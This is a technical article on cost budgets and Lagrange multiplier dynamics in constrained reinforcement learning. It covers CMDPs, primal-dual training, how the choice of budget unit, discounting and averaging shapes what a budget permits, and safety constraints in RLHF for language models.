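# Cost budgets and Lagrange multiplier dynamics in constrained reinforcement learning

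## Constrained reinforcement learning and the multiplier method

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error to do a task well while keeping the harm it causes, on average, below a limit that people set beforehand. In a typical case, a robot earns points for reaching its goals but may bump into things only so often on the way. Much of the research uses simulated robots, and the methods have also been applied to power plants, communication networks and the safety training of language models. They usually enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on harm that rises during training while the measured harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

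### Return, cost and budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action in each state. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network whose parameters are adjusted during training. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task, called an episode. Because the policy and the surroundings both involve chance, the goal of training is a high expected return, R(π), which is the average over many episodes. Some papers multiply rewards by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay, which keeps the return finite in endless episodes, but the algebra of the method is the same either way.

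The cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that counts or measures harm. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the cost is 1 at every step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost, C(π), is the total cost of an episode, averaged over episodes. The budget, d, is the largest expected cost that the trained policy may incur. Ray and colleagues set d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy could act unsafely in 25 steps per episode, on average, and still satisfy the constraint.

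With these pieces the problem is short to state:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The theory predates deep learning, and its standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the theory to neural-network policies with thousands of parameters. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the method works. People choose the limit d before training starts, and Ray and colleagues call it "a human-selected hyperparameter".

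In a simple example, a delivery robot's policy is a single number, its speed x. Driving faster delivers more parcels up to a point, but beyond that haste spoils deliveries, so the expected return is 10x − 0.5x². The cost is the number of collisions per episode, which averages x at speed x. Without a budget, the robot maximizes its return at x = 10, with a return of 50 and an average of 10 collisions. Under a budget of d = 4, its best speed is the fastest the budget permits, x = 4, which reduces the average to 4 collisions and the return to 32.

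### The Lagrangian

Reinforcement learning algorithms are good at maximising a single number and have no built-in way to respect a side condition. The Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into one they can handle by moving the condition into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. The constrained problem is equivalent to finding the minimum of L over λ for each policy π, then choosing the policy with the largest minimum. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the best. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is negative or zero, so L reaches its minimum at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The maximisation over π therefore picks the policy with the highest return among those within budget.

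Training reverses this order. It holds λ fixed, improves the policy, and then adjusts λ, which amounts to minimising over λ the best value that any policy can reach. Swapping the order is valid when at least one policy keeps its expected cost strictly below d, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The delivery robot satisfies this condition because it can stay parked and touch nothing. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Slater's condition as the standard justification for treating the min-max problem and the CMDP as equivalent. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that the two have the same optimal value in its setting, where the agent sees only part of the state.

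The weight at which the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one is the optimal multiplier, λ*. For the robot it takes two lines to find. The Lagrangian is 10x − 0.5x² − λ(x − 4), and setting its slope in x to zero gives x = 10 − λ. A speed of 4 therefore needs λ* = 6. (The multiplier also has a meaning as a price, the return that one more unit of budget would buy.)

### The training loop

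Methods that alternate between the policy and the multiplier go by the name of primal-dual methods. The standard loop has four steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Average the episode costs to estimate C(π).
3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small positive step size.
4. Improve the policy on reward − λ × cost, holding λ fixed, and go back to the first step.

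The budget d appears only in the third step. Including it in the fourth would add the constant λd to every policy's score and leave their ranking unchanged, so the policy update depends on d only through λ. Without the floor at zero, a long stretch under budget would make λ negative, and the policy would be rewarded for causing harm.

In the delivery example, suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the robot finds its best speed for each λ before the next update.

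| Round | λ | Speed and contacts | Return | Contacts over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 45.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 39.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 36.2 | 0.75 |

Each round halves the remaining excess, as λ rises towards 6 and the speed falls towards 4. The loop finds the right λ using only the budget and a count of contacts. But this smooth approach depends heavily on the assumption that the robot re-optimises fully every round. A neural-network policy changes only a little in each update, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace oscillation and overshoot to the way the standard update accumulates past violations in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

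The policy step can use almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can shift the policy. This combination is called PPO-Lagrangian. PPO uses advantages, which estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. The constrained version keeps separate advantages for reward and cost, and trains on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that relays network traffic. Moving to a crowded spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a latency-cost advantage of 1.4, while hovering at moderate power has 2.8 and 0.2. At λ = 4, moving scores 5.2 − 5.6 = −0.4 and hovering scores 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0, so training on the combined score discourages the move that training on reward alone would favour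 most.

*CSPO* (2026) proposes a newer algorithm but still calls this alternating scheme the canonical first-order approach to CMDPs. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, describes the textbook update as an idealised template, because working algorithms estimate cost from samples and may change the objective, the optimiser or the timing of the updates.

### From fixed penalties to budgets

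The older and simpler way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train as usual. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is the multiplier method with the step size set to zero, so λ stays at the value the designer chose. With a fixed penalty, the level of harm depends on the weight the designer picks, whereas a budget lets the designer specify the level of harm and leaves training to find the weight.

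Ray and colleagues argue against choosing the penalty weight in advance. A designer starts with a desired level of safety and needs the penalty that will produce it, but has no invertible map between the two to consult before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may not learn anything. In the delivery example, the map is x = 10 − λ, but we can derive it only because we know the return curve exactly. In a real task, that curve has to be discovered through training. The map also changes with details unrelated to safety. Doubling every reward in the delivery task changes the best speed to 10 − λ/2, so a penalty of 6 yields seven contacts instead of four, whereas a budget of four contacts would still limit the agent to four.

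Their second objection is that even a weight that eventually produces a safe policy does not account for any requirement to stay safe during training. This one is sound against fixed penalties, but the multiplier method only partly avoids the problem. In the table above, the robot is over budget in every round on the way to the solution.

The best-known experimental evidence on fixed penalties comes from Achiam and colleagues, who trained policies with coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. In one of their tasks, Ant-Circle, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip that reaches 3 units to either side of the centre. The cost budget was 10 per 500-step episode. With a coefficient of 1, the robot maximised reward and incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it minimised cost and never learned to earn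 any reward. The useful coefficients for this task therefore lay between 1 and 5, a range that many people would have considered narrow.

Three coefficients are a coarse sweep, and a value of 2 or 3 might have worked. The comparison also tested fixed penalties against the paper's own algorithm, CPO, which solves for a new penalty coefficient at every policy update, so it gives little evidence about the running multiplier of the standard loop. Early results on the running multiplier conflict. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept to the budget better than a primal-dual baseline, but Ray and colleagues later found the reverse across 18 Safety Gym tasks with three runs each. By the end of training, CPO's violation averaged 59 per cent of unconstrained PPO's, while PPO-Lagrangian's was under 3 per cent. But PPO-Lagrangian kept only about 24 per cent of the unconstrained return, compared with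 78 per cent for CPO. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and warn against reading the figures as the best that any of the methods can do.

More recent work supports the narrower claim that a workable penalty depends on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest value up to which the average return stayed above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level. This value was 1 in one environment, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares a learned multiplier with several fixed ones and finds that the learned one led to the smallest and least frequent violations.

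A search can find the right weight, but each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues give two examples from outside reinforcement learning. In the first, a network had to have at least half of its parameters equal to zero, and a systematic search took seven complete runs to find an acceptable coefficient. The second was a classification task with a target of 70 per cent for the average predicted probability of one class. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. They concede that a finer sweep might well have found a good coefficient, but argue that a poor coefficient changes the problem being solved, while a poor step size only worsens the solution to the intended one.

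They also argue that in some problems no fixed weight works. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. Any penalty coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the constraint, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies it with far more room than necessary. The correct answer lies strictly between these points, and no coefficient reaches it. The jump on Ant-Circle looks similar, but it may instead occur because a robot that is punished heavily before it can run may never learn to run. The published results do not separate the two explanations. The difficulty is milder for an exact CMDP that meets Slater's condition, because at λ* the constrained optimum is among the best policies of the penalised problem. That guarantee may not hold for neural networks, which can represent only some policies. Updating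 the multiplier during training does not solve the problem by itself either. On the cosine example the plain update fails to converge, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp it.

Their remaining argument is about accountability. A budget is a claim about the trained system that is either true or false, and anyone who loosens it has to change a stated number. Lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. They apply this argument only to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may fit better for a soft preference, or for a proxy measure with no clear threshold, because a hard limit can draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants.

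Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour somewhere else. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe, just as a mistake in the reward can. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and they conjecture that a rule such as not striking people will transfer between tasks more readily than a reward for assembling a particular product. That seems plausible for the cost function but less clear for the budget, because the same limit on contacts can be generous in one task and severe in another.

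## What a cost budget allows and what it leaves open

The amount of harm a budget of 25 allows depends on what one unit of cost represents, how long costs accumulate, and which statistic of the total must stay at or below 25. These choices differ between papers, so budgets with the same number can allow very different amounts of harm.

### Unit, horizon and discounting

In Safety Gym, one unit of cost is one step of unsafe behaviour, but other costs measure how bad a violation is. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses a cost function for the size of the violation in each state and a separate indicator for whether there is one. In *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024), the cost marks failure, and the learned cost estimate represents the discounted probability that the policy will fail later. If an episode ends at its first failure, this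 estimate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 25 would exclude no policy.

The length of the episode matters as much as the unit. Twenty-five unsafe steps are 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode but 5 per cent of a 500-step one. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) set a limit of 5 on a task whose episodes last at most 50 steps. This limit is lower than 25 but lets the agent behave unsafely for a larger share of a full episode, 10 per cent.

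Many papers also apply the budget to a discounted sum, in which a cost incurred t steps into the episode counts only γᵗ, for a discount factor γ slightly below 1. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the conversion. If unsafe steps make up a share q of the time and fall evenly over an episode of N steps, the matching limit on the discounted sum is

d = q(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

For q = 0.025, γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, γᴺ is negligible and d is about 0.025/0.01 = 2.5. A designer who applied the undiscounted limit of 25 to the discounted sum would therefore allow about 250 unsafe steps per episode, ten times as many as intended. *Feasible Actor-Critic* makes this conversion for its own tasks, turning a permitted rate of 0.1 into a limit of 10.

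The formula depends on unsafe steps being spread evenly across the episode. Twenty-five unsafe steps at the start have a discounted sum of about 22, but the same 25 steps halfway through have a sum of about 0.15. A robot could avoid all contact for 367 steps, spend the remaining 633 inside a hazard, and finish with a discounted cost just under 2.5. A discounted budget therefore mainly limits early harm, which is strange for a safety requirement unless people care less about later harm.

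### What an average hides

Suppose that each step in contact adds one unit of cost, episodes last 1,000 steps and there is no discounting. The budget still applies only to the mean over episodes. One policy might make contact on 25 scattered steps in every episode, while another makes none in 39 out of 40 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the other in contact. Both average 25 contact steps per episode, so both satisfy the constraint.

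Because costs of this kind cannot be negative, the mean loosely limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. With a mean of 25, at most one episode in 40 can cost 1,000 or more, and at most one in ten can cost 250 or more. Within those limits, the costs can be distributed across episodes in any way.

Eckel and colleagues object that the expected cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They illustrate this with a task in which an agent tries to approach the centre of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a forbidden zone. Two of its paths have similar total costs, but the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps is eight on one path and three on the other. The agent stays deep in the zone on the first path but keeps crossing the edge on the second, so it learns more about where the edge lies from the second.

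Their proposed measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), uses these runs. For each episode, they divide the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the largest value in each batch of episodes and average these maxima over the batches. They compute EMCC separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour later cannot offset long violations at the start.

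EMCC easily separates the two policies, giving the steady one 0.001 and the erratic one 1 in any batch that contains its bad episode. But it equates severity with duration, so a single step in which a robot hits someone at full speed would score as low as one in which it brushes against a wall. Eckel and colleagues use EMCC to compare algorithms and do not train against it, so it works as a diagnostic alongside a budget.

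### Constraints on the tail

Other formulations change the constraint itself. A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens, for instance by requiring that at most 5 per cent of episodes cost more than 25. The erratic policy satisfies this constraint, because only 2.5 per cent of its episodes cost more than 25 and the size of the excess doesn't matter.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does account for the size of the excess. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, and the designer chooses what share of episodes counts as worst. Over the worst 5 per cent, the erratic policy averages 500 and the steady one 25, so a budget of 25 on CVaR excludes the erratic policy. The average depends heavily on the share chosen. One of the algorithms that Eckel and colleagues tested, WCSAC, applies its budget to CVaR, and they set the share to the worse half of outcomes. At that setting,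 the erratic policy would average only 50.

A stricter option is to cap the cost of every episode, a limit that the steady policy meets but the erratic one exceeds. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to enforce this cap with probability one by adding the remaining share of the budget to the agent's observations. This share starts at 1 and falls at each step by the cost divided by d, with a correction for discounting. With d = 25, each contact would use 4 per cent of the budget, and the agent could behave more carefully as the budget ran out.

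These measures rank the two policies differently.

| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes costing more than 25 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Longest run of contact steps | 1 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with any contact at all | 100% | 2.5% |

The last row reverses the order. If the first contact does all the damage, as when a robot knocks over the only vase in the room, the erratic policy is much safer. If the damage grows with time in contact, the erratic policy's bad episodes could be disastrous. The right statistic therefore depends on how harm builds up in the task, which can't be determined from the cost signal alone.

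A very small budget on the mean cost can stand in for a limit on the probability of any violation. If every violation costs at least 1, the mean cost is at least the probability of a violation, so a budget of 0.05 keeps that probability at or below 5 per cent. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) derives a similar result for discounted costs. With a discount factor close enough to 1 and a short enough horizon, its cost limit is a conservative substitute for a joint chance constraint, which bounds the probability of a violation at any step. The paper acknowledges that its method for handling errors in the learned model of the environment is heuristic. The substitute can also be far stricter than necessary. The erratic policy has a 2.5 per cent chance of any contact, which is within the 5 per cent limit, but its mean cost of 25 is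 500 times the budget of 0.05.

### Constraints on every state and every history

State-wise constraints require safety at each step instead of limiting the total cost. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can stay within a trajectory budget while violating a safety limit at particular steps. They require a function h of the state to be at or below zero at every step from every starting state. Neither the steady nor the erratic policy would meet this requirement.

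In principle, enforcing a constraint at every state needs a separate multiplier for each one, and a robot with continuous positions has infinitely many states. One remedy is to train a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* does. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding up all the violations and using a single multiplier works badly because the penalty is the same everywhere, so the policy tends to be too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe near hazards. But they also report that multiplier networks worsen the oscillation of the standard update, because an error at one state spreads to its neighbours.

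In an environment with random events, even the safest policy may have some chance of reaching an unsafe state, so requiring perfect safety might rule out every policy. Ganai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with the probability that a policy starting from a given state will ever commit a violation. This probability is 1 if that state is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of the same probability over the possible next states. Their method maximises return to the extent that safety is achievable and minimises accumulated violations where it is not.

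*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Gan and Mandal (2026), still constrains expected cost, but does so throughout the episode, whereas an ordinary CMDP constrains it only from the starting state. After every history the policy can reach, the expected discounted cost from that point on must stay within a limit attached to the current state.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 4 contacts per trip on average. On 95 per cent of trips it takes open streets and averages 1 contact. On the other 5 per cent it enters a crowded yard, drives on without slowing down, and averages 60. The overall mean is 0.95 + 3 = 3.95, which is within budget. If the limit of 4 applied after every history, the robot would have to slow down once it entered the yard, because trips with few contacts elsewhere would no longer offset the contacts there. This constraint is still weaker than a state-wise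 one, because it averages over random events that have not yet happened.

With this change, the best policy may need memory, whereas in an ordinary CMDP it needs only the current state. Gan and Mandal give a small example. An episode begins in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where a risky action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 for episodes that begin in the first state and 1 for those that begin in the second. A policy with memory can take the risky action only after the second start and earn γ/2 on average, while a memoryless policy must never take it and earns nothing. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. If memory is allowed, Gan and Mandal's algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, within a small tolerance on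 each limit. The result covers problems with finitely many states and known dynamics, so it does not carry over directly to neural-network policies.

Gan and Mandal distinguish their model from two related ones, neither of which bounds the cost still to come. Anytime constraints cap the cost accumulated so far at every moment of the episode, and peak constraints limit the cost of each time step with probability one.

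### A budget of zero

The simplest way to avoid all these choices is to set d = 0. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) call a zero budget a hard constraint and a positive one a soft constraint. When costs cannot be negative, an average cost of zero means that violations have probability zero, so the mean, tail and state-wise constraints are equivalent. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that zero is the only defensible budget where a violation is catastrophic, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Ganai and colleagues likewise regard a positive average cost as incompatible with hard requirements such as avoiding collisions.

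The multiplier method, however, was designed for positive budgets. At d = 0 the measured excess C(π) − d is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues conclude that performance becomes highly sensitive to the initial value of λ, because unsafe behaviour may persist if it is small and the policy may stay too cautious permanently if it is large. Slater's condition also fails, since no policy can have a cost strictly below zero. The delivery robot can meet a zero budget only by parking, which earns a return of 0. The training loop described earlier would halve the robot's contacts each round, so they would approach zero without ever reaching it.

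Wagner and colleagues ran ten existing algorithms with a cost limit of 0, which allows no unsafe steps, on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five runs each. On the two Goal tasks, where a robot must reach targets among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian ended with average costs of 42 and 54, above even the benchmark's usual limit of 25. CPO came closer to 0, with costs of 9.3 and 13, but its returns were negative. A zero budget can sometimes be met, however. On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot has to keep to a speed limit, CPO incurred no cost and still earned a return of 880.

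Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. On the Goal tasks its returns were 2.4 and 2.1, but its average cost was still 18 on both, and about a third of its episodes contained a violation. They recommend pairing it with safeguards at deployment. The comparison is limited because the rival algorithms ran on their library's default settings, which nobody had tuned for a zero budget, and because the figures come from the last episodes of training, when random variation in the robot's actions may have caused some of the contacts.

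In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) removed that variation when they tested their final policies. On tasks where a robot pushes a box around obstacles to a goal, the Lagrangian methods still did much worse when the limit was lowered from 25 to 0, and reached no reasonable return. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Their alternative uses a separate planner, instead of the multiplier, to avoid obstacles. The learned policy picks a nearby subgoal, and the planner computes a path to it around the obstacles. On the two hardest tasks, this succeeded more than half the time, about 20 times as often as the strongest rivals with similar safety. The method requires stationary obstacles and a robot that knows which objects it may touch, and few problems outside robotics offer such a planner.

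Loosening the limit does not necessarily restore the return either, and it can allow much more harm. When Wagner and colleagues reran their baselines with a limit of 15, the policies on the easier tasks became much less safe, with costs rising roughly to the new limit, while returns rose little. On the harder tasks, returns rose modestly and safety clearly worsened.

### Compensation between safe and harmful answers

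Averaging the cost obscures more in language-model training than in robotics, because the cost can be negative. A common approach, which Safe RLHF introduced in 2023, trains a cost model on human judgements to score each answer to a prompt. Harmful answers score above zero and safe ones below, and the constraint requires the average score to be at or below zero. A very safe answer can therefore offset a harmful one elsewhere, whereas a robot that touches nothing adds zero to its total cost and so cannot offset later collisions.

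Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though its second answer is harmful. A budget on the mean cost loosely limits the share of bad robot episodes because those costs cannot fall below zero. Here costs can be negative, so any share of harmful answers below 100% can fit within the budget if the safe answers have sufficiently negative scores. Similar offsetting can occur between training iterations, but here it occurs within a single finished model.

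Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers then contribute 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 violates the constraint. During training, RePO splits each batch into safe and harmful answers by the sign of their cost. It trains on safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on harmful ones for helpfulness minus λ times cost, with the whole difference divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on the same scale. Because the rectified cost is never negative and its target is zero, λ can never fall, as is also true under a zero budget. Peng and colleagues therefore call λ a non-decreasing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier, and they cap it to stop it growing too fast.

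The method was tested on two small language models. The cost model evaluated answers to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 evaluated answers to a mostly different set.

| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
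| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show how safe answers can compensate for harmful ones. Both models had average costs well below the budget of zero, yet the cost model scored 9 per cent of one model's answers and 23 per cent of the other's as harmful. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average constraint, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, but training with rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe answers.

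It is harder to say how much of RePO's advantage comes from removing compensation. On Llama3.2-3B its average cost is also much lower, so part of the gain may come from heavier pressure towards safety. The Alpaca-7B comparison is cleaner because the average costs are close and the share of harmful answers still falls from 9.4 to 3.9 per cent, although the Safe RLHF model there was one that its developers had already released. RePO raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01 on Alpaca-7B and 0.16 on Llama3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20. The GPT-4 figures illustrate that all these constraints depend on the cost model, which was also the training signal.

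The penalty depends on whether averaging or rectifying comes first. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a rectified penalty, but it averages the costs first and then replaces a negative average with zero. For costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the penalty is zero and the harmful answer goes unpunished. The paper states that it enforces safety in expectation, and argues that constraining every sample would lead to brittle training aimed at the single worst violation. That is a fair objection to a strict worst-case constraint, but RePO's penalty partly avoids it by averaging the rectified costs, so no single answer dominates.

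*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a separate weakness of Safe RLHF, which offers no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even its average cost constraint. The paper uses a framework that guarantees, with a stated probability, that the model meets the constraint. This would give people more confidence that the true average cost is within budget, but even a model that was certain to meet the constraint could answer some prompts harmfully, as long as its other answers had low enough costs.

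## How budgets are chosen in practice

A designer who has chosen the unit of cost, the length of an episode and the statistic to limit still needs a value for the budget, d. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the budget marks this point. Suppose the delivery robot has a bumper that absorbs four light contacts per trip, and every contact after that damages the casing. The natural budget is then four contacts per trip. But if every contact does the same damage, harm keeps falling until there are no contacts, so the principle doesn't support any positive budget.

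To apply the principle, a designer has to know how harm grows with cost, which is often unknown. Published papers therefore tend to choose their budgets another way, most simply by reusing one from an earlier paper.

### The inherited default of 25

The limit of 25 comes from experiments that Ray and colleagues ran in 2019, and they give no reason for it. Safety Gym reports a cost at each step but sets no limit, leaving that choice to the designer. Their experiments used 25 for every constrained algorithm in all 18 environments. The environments combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards, so a robot on a crowded course has the same limit as one on an open course.

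The same limit later appeared in software. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced new tasks and SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and used a limit of 25 to compare SafePO with older implementations. The example code on the *Lagrangian Methods* page of SafePO's documentation sets the cost limit to 25.0 without comment, so anyone who copies the example also copies the limit. The same page states that it uses Safety Gym's training lengths.

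By 2026 the default budget of 25 was being used for tasks that did not exist when Ray and colleagues chose it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster benchmark with eight families of tasks, four of them new. It counts a policy as safe if its average episode cost is below 25, and it uses this threshold for every family even though the costs have different units. In one new task, a spider-like robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step where a leg that should stay raised touches the ground. In another, the cost grows with the distance by which a humanoid robot rises above a height limit, so the budget is an accumulated distance, and 25 would be a different limit if the simulator measured height in centimetres instead of metres. The paper also defines its constraint on the discounted cost but tests safety on the undiscounted cost. As the conversion in the previous section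 showed, the same number can be ten times as strict in one form as in the other.

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) uses a budget d of 25 on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its update changes λ in proportion to (C(π) − d)/d, the excess cost as a fraction of the budget. An excess of 25 therefore moves λ by one step size when the budget is 25, and by five when the budget is 5. A designer who lowers the budget from the default also makes λ react more strongly to the same excess, and may mistake the effect of one change for the effect of the other.

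There is good reason to use a shared limit when comparing algorithms, because if every paper chose its own, a higher return might only reflect a looser budget. Tomilin and colleagues describe the limit as an adjustable way to make a task easier or harder, which is reasonable in a benchmark. But the ranking of algorithms can also depend on the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 26 and an excellent return therefore ranks below one with a cost of 24 and a return of zero, and a limit of 30 could reverse the order.

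A given cost limit is much stricter in some tasks than in others. Ji and colleagues report each algorithm's cost as a multiple of the limit and include PPO trained with no constraint. In AntGoal1, a four-legged robot walks to a series of goals among hazards; in DoggoButton1, another four-legged robot has to press the right buttons; and in the HalfCheetah task, a running robot has to keep to a speed limit.

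| Task | Unconstrained cost as a multiple of the limit | Unconstrained cost per episode | Reduction needed to reach 25 | Best constrained return within the limit, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntGoal1 | 1.81 | 45 | 45% | 29% |
| DoggoButton1 | 7.57 | 189 | 87% | 2% |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 36.77 | 919 | 97% | 48% |

The same limit requires the first robot to cut less than half of its cost and the last to cut nearly all of it. Yet the last robot keeps the largest share of its return, because it can slow down and still run. The size of the required cost reduction therefore poorly predicts how much performance a robot will lose under a budget.

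The DoggoButton1 result may be due more to the algorithms than to a limit of 25 being too strict for the task. PPO-Lagrangian ended with a cost of 3 per cent of the limit and a return of 1 per cent of PPO's. If the budget were holding the return down, a competent policy would have used most of it. Ray and colleagues found in 2019 that constrained algorithms struggled to teach this robot to walk safely, although unconstrained training taught it to walk well.

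An inherited default budget is both convenient and weak because it requires no information about the task. It works as a common setting for experiments, but none of these papers justifies it as an acceptable level of harm.

### A fraction of what an unconstrained policy does

One way to choose a budget for a task is to train without a constraint first and measure the resulting cost. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) report in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the researchers who ran the 2020 experiments with the FOCOPS algorithm first used unconstrained PPO to find the typical range of costs, then picked limits within that range.

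Without a constraint, the delivery robot drives at speed 10 and averages 10 contacts, so a designer who wanted to halve the harm would set d = 5. This guarantees that the budget binds, which is useful in an experiment. Suppose the parcels then become more valuable and the return changes to 20x − 0.5x². The unconstrained robot now drives at speed 20 and averages 20 contacts, so the same rule gives d = 10. The tolerated harm doubles because the parcels are worth more, although the people and objects in the robot's way have not changed.

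The method also needs a full run of a policy that ignores safety. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot the designer would have to cause harm before setting a limit on it.

### The permitted frequency of an event

Roy and colleagues wanted to avoid this preliminary run. They worked on video game characters at Ubisoft and wanted designers with no feel for cost totals to be able to specify what a character should do. They restricted the cost to a signal that equals 1 when a named event happens at a step and 0 otherwise, so a budget directly limits how often the event happens.

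This calculation reverses the earlier conversion from a share of unsafe steps to a discounted limit. Dividing the budget by the sum of the discount weights over an episode gives the permitted frequency of the event, which a person can set as a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the episode length or the discount factor. In practice, Roy and colleagues measure the undiscounted share of steps in each batch on which the event occurs, so late events count as much as early ones.

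In one example, a character has to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and not running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. The designer can turn a minimum frequency into a maximum by swapping the ones and zeros in the signal, because looking at the marker at least 90 per cent of the time is the same as looking away at most 10 per cent of the time.

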